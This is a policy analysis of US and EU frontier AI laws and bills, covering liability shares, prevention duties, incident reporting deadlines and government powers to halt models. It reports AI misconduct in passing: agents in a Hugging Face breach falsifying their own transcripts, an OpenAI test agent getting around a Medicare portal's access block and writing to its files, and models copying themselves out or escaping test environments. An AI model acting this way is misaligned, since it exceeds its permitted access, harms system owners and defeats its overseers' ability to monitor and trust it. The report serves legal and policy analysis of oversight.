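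Some states also allow a jury in a negligence case to assign a share of fault to the criminal. If the jury gave the criminal 50 percent and kept the same ratio between the companies, the original developer's share would be 35 percent and the fine-tuner's 15 percent. Under several liability, the victims would receive only $800 million if the criminal had no money.

| Rule | Original developer pays | Fine-tuner pays | Victims receive |
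|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $1.9 billion | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Several liability, no share for the criminal | $1.4 billion | $100 million | $1.5 billion |
| Several liability, half assigned to the criminal | $700 million | $100 million | $800 million |

States follow different rules, and some mix them. In negligence cases, California generally makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills but only severally liable for pain and suffering.

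Joint liability makes the original developer, rather than the victims, bear the cost of a share of the harm that the court attributed to someone else. This can seem unfair to the developer, but the victims had no part in the harm. Before licensing its model to another company for fine-tuning, the developer can also protect itself to some extent by checking that company's finances or requiring it to carry insurance. It cannot do this with a stranger who downloads an open-weight model.

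The 70 and 30 percent figures would be hard to establish. The ARCH Act directs courts to consider how much each developer contributed to the model's capabilities and deployment, and how close its actions were to the harm. If the original developer taught a model chemistry and the fine-tuner removed its refusals, both steps may have been necessary for the attack. No experiment can assign percentages to two causes that were both necessary, so a court would have to judge which company had acted less responsibly or had more control.

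The bill would void contracts that require a customer to cover a frontier developer's liability under the act. Two frontier developers could still agree in advance how to share the cost.

### Getting the evidence

The developer holds much of the evidence about causation, such as conversation logs. When an agent is involved, investigators also need a record of the commands it ran. This record must be kept somewhere the agent cannot edit, because some agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified their own transcripts.

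In American courts, a claimant must show a judge a plausible claim before seeing the developer's records. This is a serious obstacle for a claimant who cannot tell which model the attacker used or what output it gave. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* both ended at the pleading stage. Victims may have to wait until the police have searched the attacker's computer, and a criminal investigation can take years.

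By then the logs may be gone. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers published safety documents but not users' conversations. A company must preserve relevant records once it should expect a lawsuit, and a court can penalize it for destroying them. But a federal judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company only if it intended to deprive the other side of them. A company would not face that penalty for routinely deleting logs before anyone knew of the attack.

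The Future of Life Institute argues for strict liability on the grounds that victims cannot prove negligence when design and safety decisions are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". Strict liability solves only part of this problem, because victims would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm. The ARCH Act gives them no special right to see logs and no presumption of causation.

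The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume causation when the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. A producer also cannot reduce its liability to the victim on the ground that a third party's act helped cause the damage.

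Under a narrower American rule, a jury may infer carelessness from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it, if the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident. This could help a company whose servers were attacked by a developer's AI agents during a test, because the developer controlled the agents and the test environment. It would do little for the hospital patient, because an attacker can sometimes get around even carefully designed safeguards.

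A legislature could allow courts to presume that missing logs would have supported the victim's account if the developer hosted the model and failed to keep logs of activity that its own systems had flagged as dangerous. Requiring logs only for flagged activity would avoid storing everyone's private conversations for years, though an attack that the monitoring missed would leave no record. The rule could not apply to open-weight models that attackers run on their own computers.

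## Testing, safeguards and security before harm occurs

Prevention duties apply before anyone has been hurt, when causation is not yet at issue, and a developer can breach one even while its model is working perfectly. The laws and bills compared here contain six main prevention duties. The weaker ones let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, while the strongest leave that decision to a court.

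| Duty, weakest first | Text and status | How a developer could comply and still release a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | SB 53 (California, enacted); amended RAISE Act (New York, enacted) | Publish a plan that promises little |
| Follow the plan | The same two laws | Keep those few promises |
| Have an outsider audit compliance | SB 315 (Illinois, enacted); FRONTIER Act (federal, pending bill) | Show the auditor that it kept them |
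| Keep risk at an acceptable level | EU Code of Practice (voluntary, under the enacted AI Act) | Choose lenient criteria and persuade the regulator that they are sound |
| Take reasonable care to prevent the harm | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Take every worthwhile precaution, even though a large risk remains |
| Do not deploy at unreasonable risk | Original RAISE Act (New York, signed, then replaced); SB 1047 had a similar ban | Only by persuading a court that the risk was reasonable |

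The American statutes call the safety plan a "frontier AI framework". According to METR's comparison of these laws, a large developer's commitments in its framework are legally binding in all three states, and a company that breaks one can be fined. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep specific promises out of the document. A company that promises to test its models for virology skills every month breaks the law if it misses a month, so it is safer legally to promise testing "as appropriate", which is hard to break. New York limits this problem somewhat by requiring more detail than California does.

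SB 53's fines are also small compared with the cost of some safeguards. If a company promises in its plan to maintain a safeguard that costs $40 million a year, it could leave the safeguard out and owe $1 million, unless a court found many separate violations. The FRONTIER Act would count each day as a new violation, so the maximum fine would reach $40 million after 40 days. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million.

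### From a list of risks to a release decision

A hypothetical large developer has signed the EU Code of Practice and wants to release a new frontier model in California and the EU in 2027.

The first step is to name the risks. SB 53 lists risks in its definition of catastrophic risk. The Code's list, as METR summarizes it, also includes harmful manipulation and covers cyberattacks whether or not the model acts alone. Neither list includes accidental infrastructure failures or bad medical advice, so a developer that cares about those has to add them itself.

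The developer then sets capability thresholds, which define the capabilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A threshold for chemistry might be that the model can guide someone with a science degree through every step of making a known nerve agent. The developer should write the thresholds down before testing begins. Otherwise, a team under pressure to release could raise them after seeing the results. SB 53 does not specify where to set the thresholds. The Code calls for tiers of capability with a safety margin, so that a testing error does not let a dangerous model through.

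Testers must turn off the model's refusals and spend enough time and computing power to get good work out of it. Otherwise the results mostly reflect the testers' lack of effort, not the model's abilities. The Code says that evaluators should have adequate access, which can include versions with few safeguards and the model's written reasoning, and it recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. It also expects independent outside evaluators for each new model, and at least every six months for the most capable ones. A developer can skip the outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

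SB 53 is much weaker on this point, because it requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. Voluntary agreements fill part of the gap. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, evaluate their models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements.

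OpenAI's *Advancing AI Safety Through State and Federal Action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says this is because no private company can match the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers. This argument is most persuasive for nuclear and biological weapons, where a private tester may not be allowed to know the correct answers.

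If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds the safeguards specified in its plan and tests them, because a filter that stops a direct request may fail when someone splits the request into 20 harmless-looking questions.

The developer must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model without its filters. The Code requires the company to set a "security goal" naming the kinds of attacker it will keep out. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, but need not include intelligence services. METR notes that insiders include the model itself if it tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. SB 53 requires the company to describe its security in its plan and then follow that description.

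Under the Code, the company may then release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable by criteria that it set and justified in advance. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment. The company must send the European AI Office a report justifying its conclusion before it puts the model on the EU market, but it does not have to wait for the office's approval.

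Developers need to make separate decisions about using a model internally and releasing it. A model can attack someone before any customer has used it, as the Hugging Face breach showed, and a developer may rely on an unreleased model for months. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. The FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries for the Commerce Department, and would require a large developer's plan to explain how test results affect its decision to use a model internally.

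After release, the company monitors how people use the model and tests it again when something important changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could need a new assessment after significantly changing how it deploys the model, such as by publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it. Either change lets outsiders remove the model's safeguards, even if the underlying model is the same.

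### Biology, cyber and infrastructure

The steps are the same for every safety harm, but the safeguards differ a great deal.

For biology, the developer mainly has to decide what to refuse and whom to trust. Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly honest people. For example, if attackers held 10 of the 10 million conversations about biology in a month, a filter that caught 95 percent of attackers' conversations and wrongly blocked 1 percent of the rest would stop nine or ten attackers' conversations and about 100,000 honest ones. The developer can block fewer honest users by checking who they are. A virologist whose university confirms her job and her laboratory's safety approval could use a version with fewer refusals, while the public version would refuse detailed help with making a pathogen more transmissible.

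Screening users does not prevent honest mistakes, so the developer also has to test whether the model gives a trusted scientist correct advice about containment. These filters and checks do not work for an open-weight model, since people run it on their own computers. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, though a determined user with the right research papers can add some of it back.

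In cybersecurity, an attacker and a defender often make exactly the same request. A bank's security team and a thief both want to know where the bank's software is weak. Refusing everyone would leave the bank worse protected, so developers can give different users different levels of access:

- anyone can ask the model to explain or repair code;
- a verified business can ask it to look for flaws in systems that the business has shown it owns;
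- a small group of vetted specialists can ask it to write working attacks.

Developers also need to isolate their own tests. The test network should have no route to the internet, the agents should be unable to contact one another unless the test requires it, and a monitor that they cannot alter should record what they do. Someone must also be willing to stop the test. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw a warning about their agents and let the evaluation continue. If a developer's plan said that a test must stop at any sign of escape until a senior manager has reviewed it, SB 53 would make that rule legally binding.

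For infrastructure, the operator has the most useful controls. A water company can require a person to approve any command that is hard to reverse, set pressure limits in equipment that the model can't change, and have its staff practice running the plant by hand. The developer can help by announcing updates, releasing them gradually and keeping the old version available. If 30 power utilities use the same model and the developer updates three of them a week before the rest, a serious fault in the update should cut off three regions instead of 30, and the other utilities can supply those regions with power.

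The state frontier laws mostly impose duties on developers, not on operators. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate the companies that use AI systems, so a state could still require a water company to keep its manual controls.

### The arithmetic of reasonable care

SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care", the standard that courts already apply in negligence. Lawyers often explain this standard with Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under the formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

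Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of contributing to a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $40 million a year would reduce the chance to 0.1 percent. The expected loss would fall from $50 million a year to $5 million. Leaving the safeguard out would be careless because it costs less than the $45 million a year it is expected to save.

The calculation counts everyone's losses, including those the developer would not have to pay for, which may be large. In the earlier power cut, a careless developer that lost every lawsuit would still have paid only about 15 percent of the losses. At that rate, the safeguard would save this developer $6.75 million a year, so a company that considered only its own finances would not spend $40 million on it. A prevention duty is most useful in cases like this, where the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to persuade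 a company to buy the safeguard.

Courts usually ask jurors what a reasonable company would have done, not to do this calculation. Jurors may also care whether the company ignored warnings or put the risk on people who had no say. But the formula shows what evidence is relevant, and why it is a poor defense to say that a disaster was unlikely, even when, as here, the chance was only 1 percent a year.

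### The FRONTIER Act's balance of benefits and risk

The pending federal bill uses a different test. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a very large developer's precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this definition "the benchmark" for the licensed assessors.

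On one reading, the assessor compares the model's total benefits with the remaining risk. If the model in the example is worth $2 billion a year to its users, it passes easily, with or without the safeguard.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a $5 billion loss | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected yearly loss | $50 million | $5 million |
| Yearly cost of the safeguard | $0 | $40 million |
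| Loss and safeguard together | $50 million | $45 million |
| Reasonable care? | No | Yes |
| Do benefits of $2 billion outweigh the risk? | Yes | Yes |

The model would keep passing until the yearly chance of disaster reached 40 percent, when the expected loss would equal the $2 billion in benefits. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable danger this reading allows. The benefits may also be unrelated to the missing safeguard. Most of the $2 billion might come from people who use the model to write business software, who would lose nothing if the model stopped helping with attacks on hospitals.

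The assessor could not easily correct this. Under the bill, assessors are to recommend changes "necessary to achieve" the acceptable level, and a model already at that level needs none. An assessor might argue that precautions must be "adequate to *ensure*" the balance, so uncertain estimates call for a wide margin. But a margin could change the result only if benefits and risk were close, and here the benefits are 40 times larger.

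The safeguard could also become mandatory in other ways. A large developer's plan would have to explain how it incorporates widely accepted best practices, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for plans and assessments. If most competitors had already adopted the safeguard voluntarily, these rules could require it, depending on what the Under Secretary writes.

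A law can still sensibly require that benefits be compared with risk. A model might have the same 1 percent risk, benefits of only $30 million a year and no safeguard that would help. Its developer would have left out no worthwhile precaution, yet releasing the model would do more harm than good on average. A negligence court could reach the same conclusion by treating the release itself as careless, but the federal test makes this comparison directly. Congress could keep its test and also require developers to adopt every safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

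### The deployment ban that New York dropped

New York's amendment of March 2026 removed the original RAISE Act's ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act differ most clearly from the original RAISE Act in how they treat an honest but reckless company. Suppose a company's tests find that a new model gives expert-level help with nerve agents. The company publishes this result accurately but releases the model without safeguards, as its published plan permits if the chief executive considers the release worthwhile. It has probably complied with SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which require it to tell the truth and follow its plan. Under the original RAISE Act, it could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million from the day of release.

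Developers had a fair complaint that the ban was unclear. "Unreasonable" has no fixed meaning for frontier models, and no court had applied it to one, so a company might have learned that it had broken the law only when it was sued. A cautious company could have held back a useful model for months because it feared a prosecutor would disagree with its judgment.

But negligence law already uses the same vague word, and businesses cope with it. The ban would have applied that standard before anyone died instead of afterward. Without the ban, New York cannot use this act to stop the reckless company's release, however clear the danger. The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government an emergency power to stop a release, but only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

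### Probabilities that nobody can measure

All the calculations above use invented probabilities, and a critic can object that real ones do not exist. No frontier model has caused a $5 billion loss, so there is no record to calculate the frequency of such losses from.

Uncertainty about the probability of harm is a serious problem when a safeguard's cost is close to its expected benefit. A $40 million safeguard that removes 90 percent of the risk of a $5 billion loss is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss without the safeguard is at least 0.89 percent a year. No expert can tell whether the true figure is 1 percent or 0.8 percent, and a company should not be found negligent because a jury preferred one guess to the other.

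Many decisions about safeguards don't require a precise estimate of the risk. A $2 million safeguard with the same effect is worthwhile if the yearly chance of harm is above about 1 in 2,250. Experts whose estimates differ by a factor of ten might all put the chance above that level, in which case their disagreement doesn't change the decision. A developer that leaves its model weights on a server without two-step login doesn't need a forecast to know that it should add that protection.

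The Code avoids part of the difficulty by using tiers of capability instead of probabilities, which gives the regulator something to check. A tester can find out, for example, whether a model writes working attack code for a well-defended system. The result is weak evidence of how many people will try to use the model that way, and a developer could spend too much guarding against an ability that no attacker wants. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an assessor would have to estimate the probability and size of both the risk and the benefits. Most of the information about benefits would come from the developer, which has a strong incentive to be optimistic.

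### Paperwork and the people who check it

A company can also follow every procedure and still be unsafe. Illinois will require audits from January 1, 2028, but METR explains that these are procedural. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its plan and issued the required reports, but does not assess whether the models are safe, so the reckless company described above would pass.

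A procedural audit still catches one common failure, where a developer has a good plan but doesn't follow it when a release is late. Employees can catch this too, and they can expose a developer that only pretends to test. California prohibits retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, and it requires developers to give their risk staff a way to raise concerns anonymously with the company's leaders.

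When developers' plans promise too little, someone else has to set a minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, proposes that the federal government hold every covered developer's plan to minimum standards of adequacy, with independent checks on compliance. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accepts that much of the expertise is inside the laboratories but argues that developers alone should not set the standards.

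The FRONTIER Act follows a similar approach for very large developers. The licensed assessor would report at least every six months on whether their precautions are adequate. The developer would have 14 days to say what it had done or intended to do about any recommended changes, and the assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether this was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the assessor's key findings, along with that opinion.

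It is less clear whether the developer must then make any corrections. The bill lists the violations that lead to fines, such as refusing access or filing no response, but it doesn't expressly penalize a developer for responding that it will do nothing. The developer would still have to publish a redacted version of a critical report. The Under Secretary could write regulations that make some corrections mandatory. Without them, the government could force a change only if the danger were serious enough for an emergency order.

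The assessors might also be too friendly to developers. Each developer would choose and pay its own assessor, and few companies are likely to qualify as "very large" under the bill. If only five did, an assessor that lost one as a client might lose most of its income and have only four other potential clients.

Under the bill, applicants for an assessor's license must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report every year on assessors' independence. The Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment to check an earlier one. An assessor can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate precautions, unless the assessor had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and done its own work properly. This gives assessors a reason to report problems, but it may also lead them to recommend more than is necessary, since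 an extra recommendation does them no harm and could save their license.

Under these rules, assessors still have a conflict of interest because their income depends on the companies they judge. Congress could remove most of this conflict by letting the Under Secretary assign assessors to developers and pay the assessors from a fee on the industry.

### Standards that do not exist yet

In its June critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology said that evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors would all take years to build. Its main concern was that if Congress displaced state laws at once and the federal standards came later, there could be a period in which neither applied.

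The FRONTIER Act has this problem as introduced. Its limit on state laws would take effect on enactment, and Trahan's office says it targets closely related laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But large developers would have a year to publish their federal plans, and very large developers would not need an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first assessor able to take the work. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and issued a license that same day, the duty to use an assessor would begin about 18 months after the bill became law.

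Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, made a related criticism of the June discussion draft that preceded the bill. He considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. Trahan's November outline would largely solve the timing problem, since stronger state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Methods for such audits are among those the institute said did not exist.

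Immature methods are a reason to phase duties in, but a weak reason to have none. A developer can secure its model weights and isolate its test network with methods that other industries have used for years. Uncertain tests also improve with use, and the bill would allow for that by requiring a yearly review of the rules for safety plans and revoking the licenses of assessors whose methods become obsolete.

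### The Cantwell framework

On October 7, 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed federal standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm. MeriTalk reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the risk-based standards. The risks include cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of control, and agents that escape from secure test environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would verify that a developer met the standards before it released a covered model.

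If this became law, it would be stronger than any duty in the enacted American statutes. It would also let a developer know before release whether it had done enough, unlike the ban in the original RAISE Act.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked part of the plan because NIST usually writes voluntary guidance with industry and revises it often, which Cato considers better than a fixed mandate. But it warned that mandatory standards, combined with an audit that a developer must pass before release, could become an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. It also found the outline unclear on whether developers must pass an audit before release. According to the introduction, developers should not release covered models before an audit, but the audit section does not make passing one a condition of release. Cato also objected that the outline does not address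 whether federal law would override state law.

Cato is right that prior approval has drawbacks. If a monthlong audit delays a model that would have helped hospitals find flaws in their software, attackers have another month to use those flaws. Approval would also give officials power over companies they dislike. Voluntary standards avoid both problems, but the reckless company in the nerve-agent example could ignore them. A compromise would be to make the standards mandatory, let most models go on sale without waiting for the audit, and require an audit before release only for models that cross a dangerous capability threshold.

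Cantwell may have the chance to turn her outline into a bill, since Democrats will control the Senate from January and she could become the committee's chair. In the House, Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He wants it to set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

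## Reporting, containing and repairing after an incident

When prevention fails, the law can also require a developer to report the incident, contain it, correct its cause and repair the damage. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The developer reports the break-in to the authorities and the hospital, and contains it by stopping the agent before it reaches more machines. It corrects the cause by, for example, retraining the model or closing a gap in its test environment. It repairs the damage by paying a contractor to rebuild the hospital's servers.

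A company can perform one of these duties well and neglect the rest. The American laws have detailed rules on reporting but little on the other three, and none of them requires a developer to repair a victim's losses.

| Duty | SB 53 (California) and amended RAISE Act (New York), both enacted | FRONTIER Act (federal, pending bill) | EU AI Act (enacted) and Code of Practice (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
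| Report | To a state office | To the Commerce Department | To the European AI Office |
| Contain | As the developer's own plan provides | The same, plus government orders to suspend or restrict a model | The Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Correct | As the developer's own plan provides | The same, plus fresh assessments of the largest developers | The Commission can demand safeguards against a serious systemic risk |
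| Make good | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The New York State Legislature text creates no right for victims to sue, though it expressly leaves their existing rights and remedies alone.

### Which events a developer must report

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act share the definition of "critical safety incident" described earlier. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control over the model, counts only if it kills or injures someone. Under both state laws, one injury is enough, and it need not be serious. If an escaped model caused one person to break a wrist, the developer would have to report it, although the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 51 casualties. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement. The state definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's deception of its developer if this happens outside a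 test for deception and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

All three texts also set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer finds that an incident may be about to kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Under the state laws, this duty may not begin until someone has been hurt. If an escaped model is changing the settings on a hospital's drug pumps but has not yet hurt anyone, the escape is not a critical safety incident unless the model has also deceived its developer in the way the definition describes. The FRONTIER Act covers this case because loss of control is an incident by itself.

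### When the clock starts

The ordinary deadlines range from two days to 15, but the event that starts the clock can matter as much as its length.

| Text and status | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (enacted) | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| Amended RAISE Act (enacted, in force from January 2027) | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
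| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |

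SB 53 does not define "discovering". A developer whose staff have seen signs of a break-in could argue that it has not yet discovered an incident, and that the 15 days to report one begin when its investigation confirms what happened. A slow investigation would then postpone the deadline.

New York's second trigger is meant to prevent this, since a company can learn the facts of an incident long before it formally determines that one occurred. But the two triggers are joined by "or", so a developer might claim that it can choose the later one. A court should reject that claim, because the facts nearly always come before the determination and the second trigger would then have almost no effect. The FRONTIER Act removes the doubt by using only the second trigger.

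A 72-hour deadline leaves little time for lawyers and engineers to agree on whether an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to set up a process in advance for distinguishing these incidents from technical bugs.

Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, even if it has known for weeks that a power grid failed. The deadline is shorter for a failed grid than for a death, possibly because a disruption may still be spreading when the report arrives, so the authorities can do something about it.

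The first report is often wrong or incomplete. The Code requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It also calls for an account of the developer's response. SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

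### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent was looking for figures on public medicine spending as part of an internal test. The site blocked its access to some material, and the agent got around the block. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) adds that it wrote to files on the system. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal records.

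OpenAI reportedly learned of the intrusion on August 11, while reviewing earlier tests for unintended behavior. On September 1 its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and, according to Mynavi News, did not mention the intrusion. OpenAI notified the government on September 10 by writing to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* states that Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, alerted the national cybersecurity center on September 15, and that the prime minister's office heard that weekend. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays within the Australian government too.

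OpenAI told ITPro that it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". Thirty days is much longer than any of the four deadlines. If the intrusion had been reportable and the clock had started on August 11, the report would have been due on August 14 under the New York and federal rules, August 16 under the Code's rule for cybersecurity breaches, and August 26 in California. A report on September 10 would have been 27 days late under the FRONTIER Act, which counts each day as a separate violation, so the maximum penalty would have been $27 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, and the penalty applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report.

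But the intrusion probably was not reportable in California, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around the Australian site's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI. New York's law has the same definition and was not yet in force. Under the FRONTIER Act, the answer would depend on "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The intrusion qualifies if the term includes a model going beyond what its developer intended, but not if it means that the developer can no longer stop the model, because OpenAI could have ended the test at any time. The Code would require a report only if the breach was "serious", which is debatable because the agent took only statistics but also altered a government system.

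The deadlines also would not have shortened the longest delay in the OpenAI case, the 54 of the 84 days between intrusion and notice that passed before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. With the same delay in discovery, a developer that met New York's deadline exactly would still have reported 57 days after the intrusion. None of the texts counts the deadline from when a careful company would have noticed the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may never face a deadline. Its published plan has to describe how it identifies incidents, but the developer largely decides how closely to monitor for them.

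Even a timely report would have gone to a regulator in Sacramento, New York, Washington or Brussels. **None of the four texts requires a developer to tell the victim.** California and New York exempt the reports from public records requests. The states may share the reports with other government bodies, but neither law provides for telling a private company that an agent has been in its servers. The states will publish yearly summaries, the first due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. These summaries are anonymized and aggregated, so a victim could not recognize its own case.

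Data breach laws do not fill this gap. In the United States, they generally require the organization that held personal data to notify the people affected, which it cannot do if it has not noticed the intruder. The Australian government seems not to have noticed the agent, since its task force is investigating why nobody detected it. The task force will also consider whether OpenAI committed a crime.

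A better rule would require a developer to notify the owner of any system its model has entered without permission, within a few days and through a contact known to be monitored. The notice should list the files and accounts the model touched. The duty would not need a casualty threshold, because sending an email takes little effort. Employees can help enforce such rules by reporting incidents that their managers have kept quiet. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 protects whistleblowers, while the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

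### Containing a model on the developer's own servers

A developer that hosts its model can respond in stages. Suppose it finds that a new version helps thieves break into payment terminals. It can first restrict the model by closing suspicious accounts, blocking that type of request, or removing a tool that lets the model run commands. If the fault came with the latest update, it can roll back to the previous version. If neither works, it can suspend the model for everyone. Each stage is more reliable than the one before but interrupts more honest users, so a good plan specifies in advance who may order each one and on what evidence.

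Prompt notice to the victim is part of containment as well as reporting, because stopping the model does not undo what it has already done on other systems. An agent may have stolen passwords that still work, left a hidden way back in or copied itself to a machine the developer does not control. Even if OpenAI had suspended all its models on August 11, the files its agent had written to the Medicare system would still have been there. Services Australia could check those files only after it learned of them.

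The developer also has to preserve the evidence. Deleting a misbehaving agent along with its records would stop the agent, but the victim could no longer find out what the agent had changed.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot switch off other people's copies. It can remove the model from its website, which prevents some new downloads, and offer a corrected version. Honest users may install that version, but an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. The developer also may not know who has the model, so it may be unable to notify them as a carmaker would notify the registered owners of a faulty car. Anyone who has the weights can also make more copies.

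A government order would not help much either. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act extends a suspension to modified versions of the model and, by default, to later models trained largely on its outputs. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them alone.

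### Who may order a halt

A developer will usually contain an obvious disaster without being ordered to, so a government needs the power to halt a model mainly when the developer disagrees about the danger, or agrees but does not want to lose the revenue.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not give their states this power. The FRONTIER Act and the draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October 2026 would both create a federal version. They use the same casualty and damage thresholds, but under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before using it, as CNA reports.

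| | FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | Anthropic's draft (not introduced as of early November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at Commerce's request |
| When a judge is involved | After a final order | Before any order |
| Longest halt without a judge | 45 days, then final orders of 90 days at a time unless the developer sues | None |
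| Other federal agencies | May not halt a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk | May not suspend a model |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary, who issued the order, has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. A final order can follow, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the danger persists.

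Except for constitutional claims, a court could review the matter only after a final order. It could then overturn an order that was unlawful or "arbitrary", meaning the judge would ask whether the Secretary had reasons and evidence, not whether the Secretary was right. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

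The order can be limited to a single use, group of users or channel of access rather than the whole model, and it must state the conditions for lifting it. This is sensible because most dangers do not justify cutting off everyone.

Speed is the main argument for letting the Secretary decide. A judge may know nothing about AI and would have to hear from experts while the danger continued. The main argument for letting a judge decide is the harm that a mistaken or abusive suspension could do. If a company earned $20 billion a year from one model, a wrongful 45-day suspension would cost it about $2.5 billion in revenue, and its users might lose much more. An administration could also use the power against a company it disliked. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, and that the US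 government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

A court procedure could be fast if Congress allowed judges to act on preliminary evidence. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side, and such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. Congress could also combine the two bills by letting the Secretary halt a model immediately for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for a longer halt.

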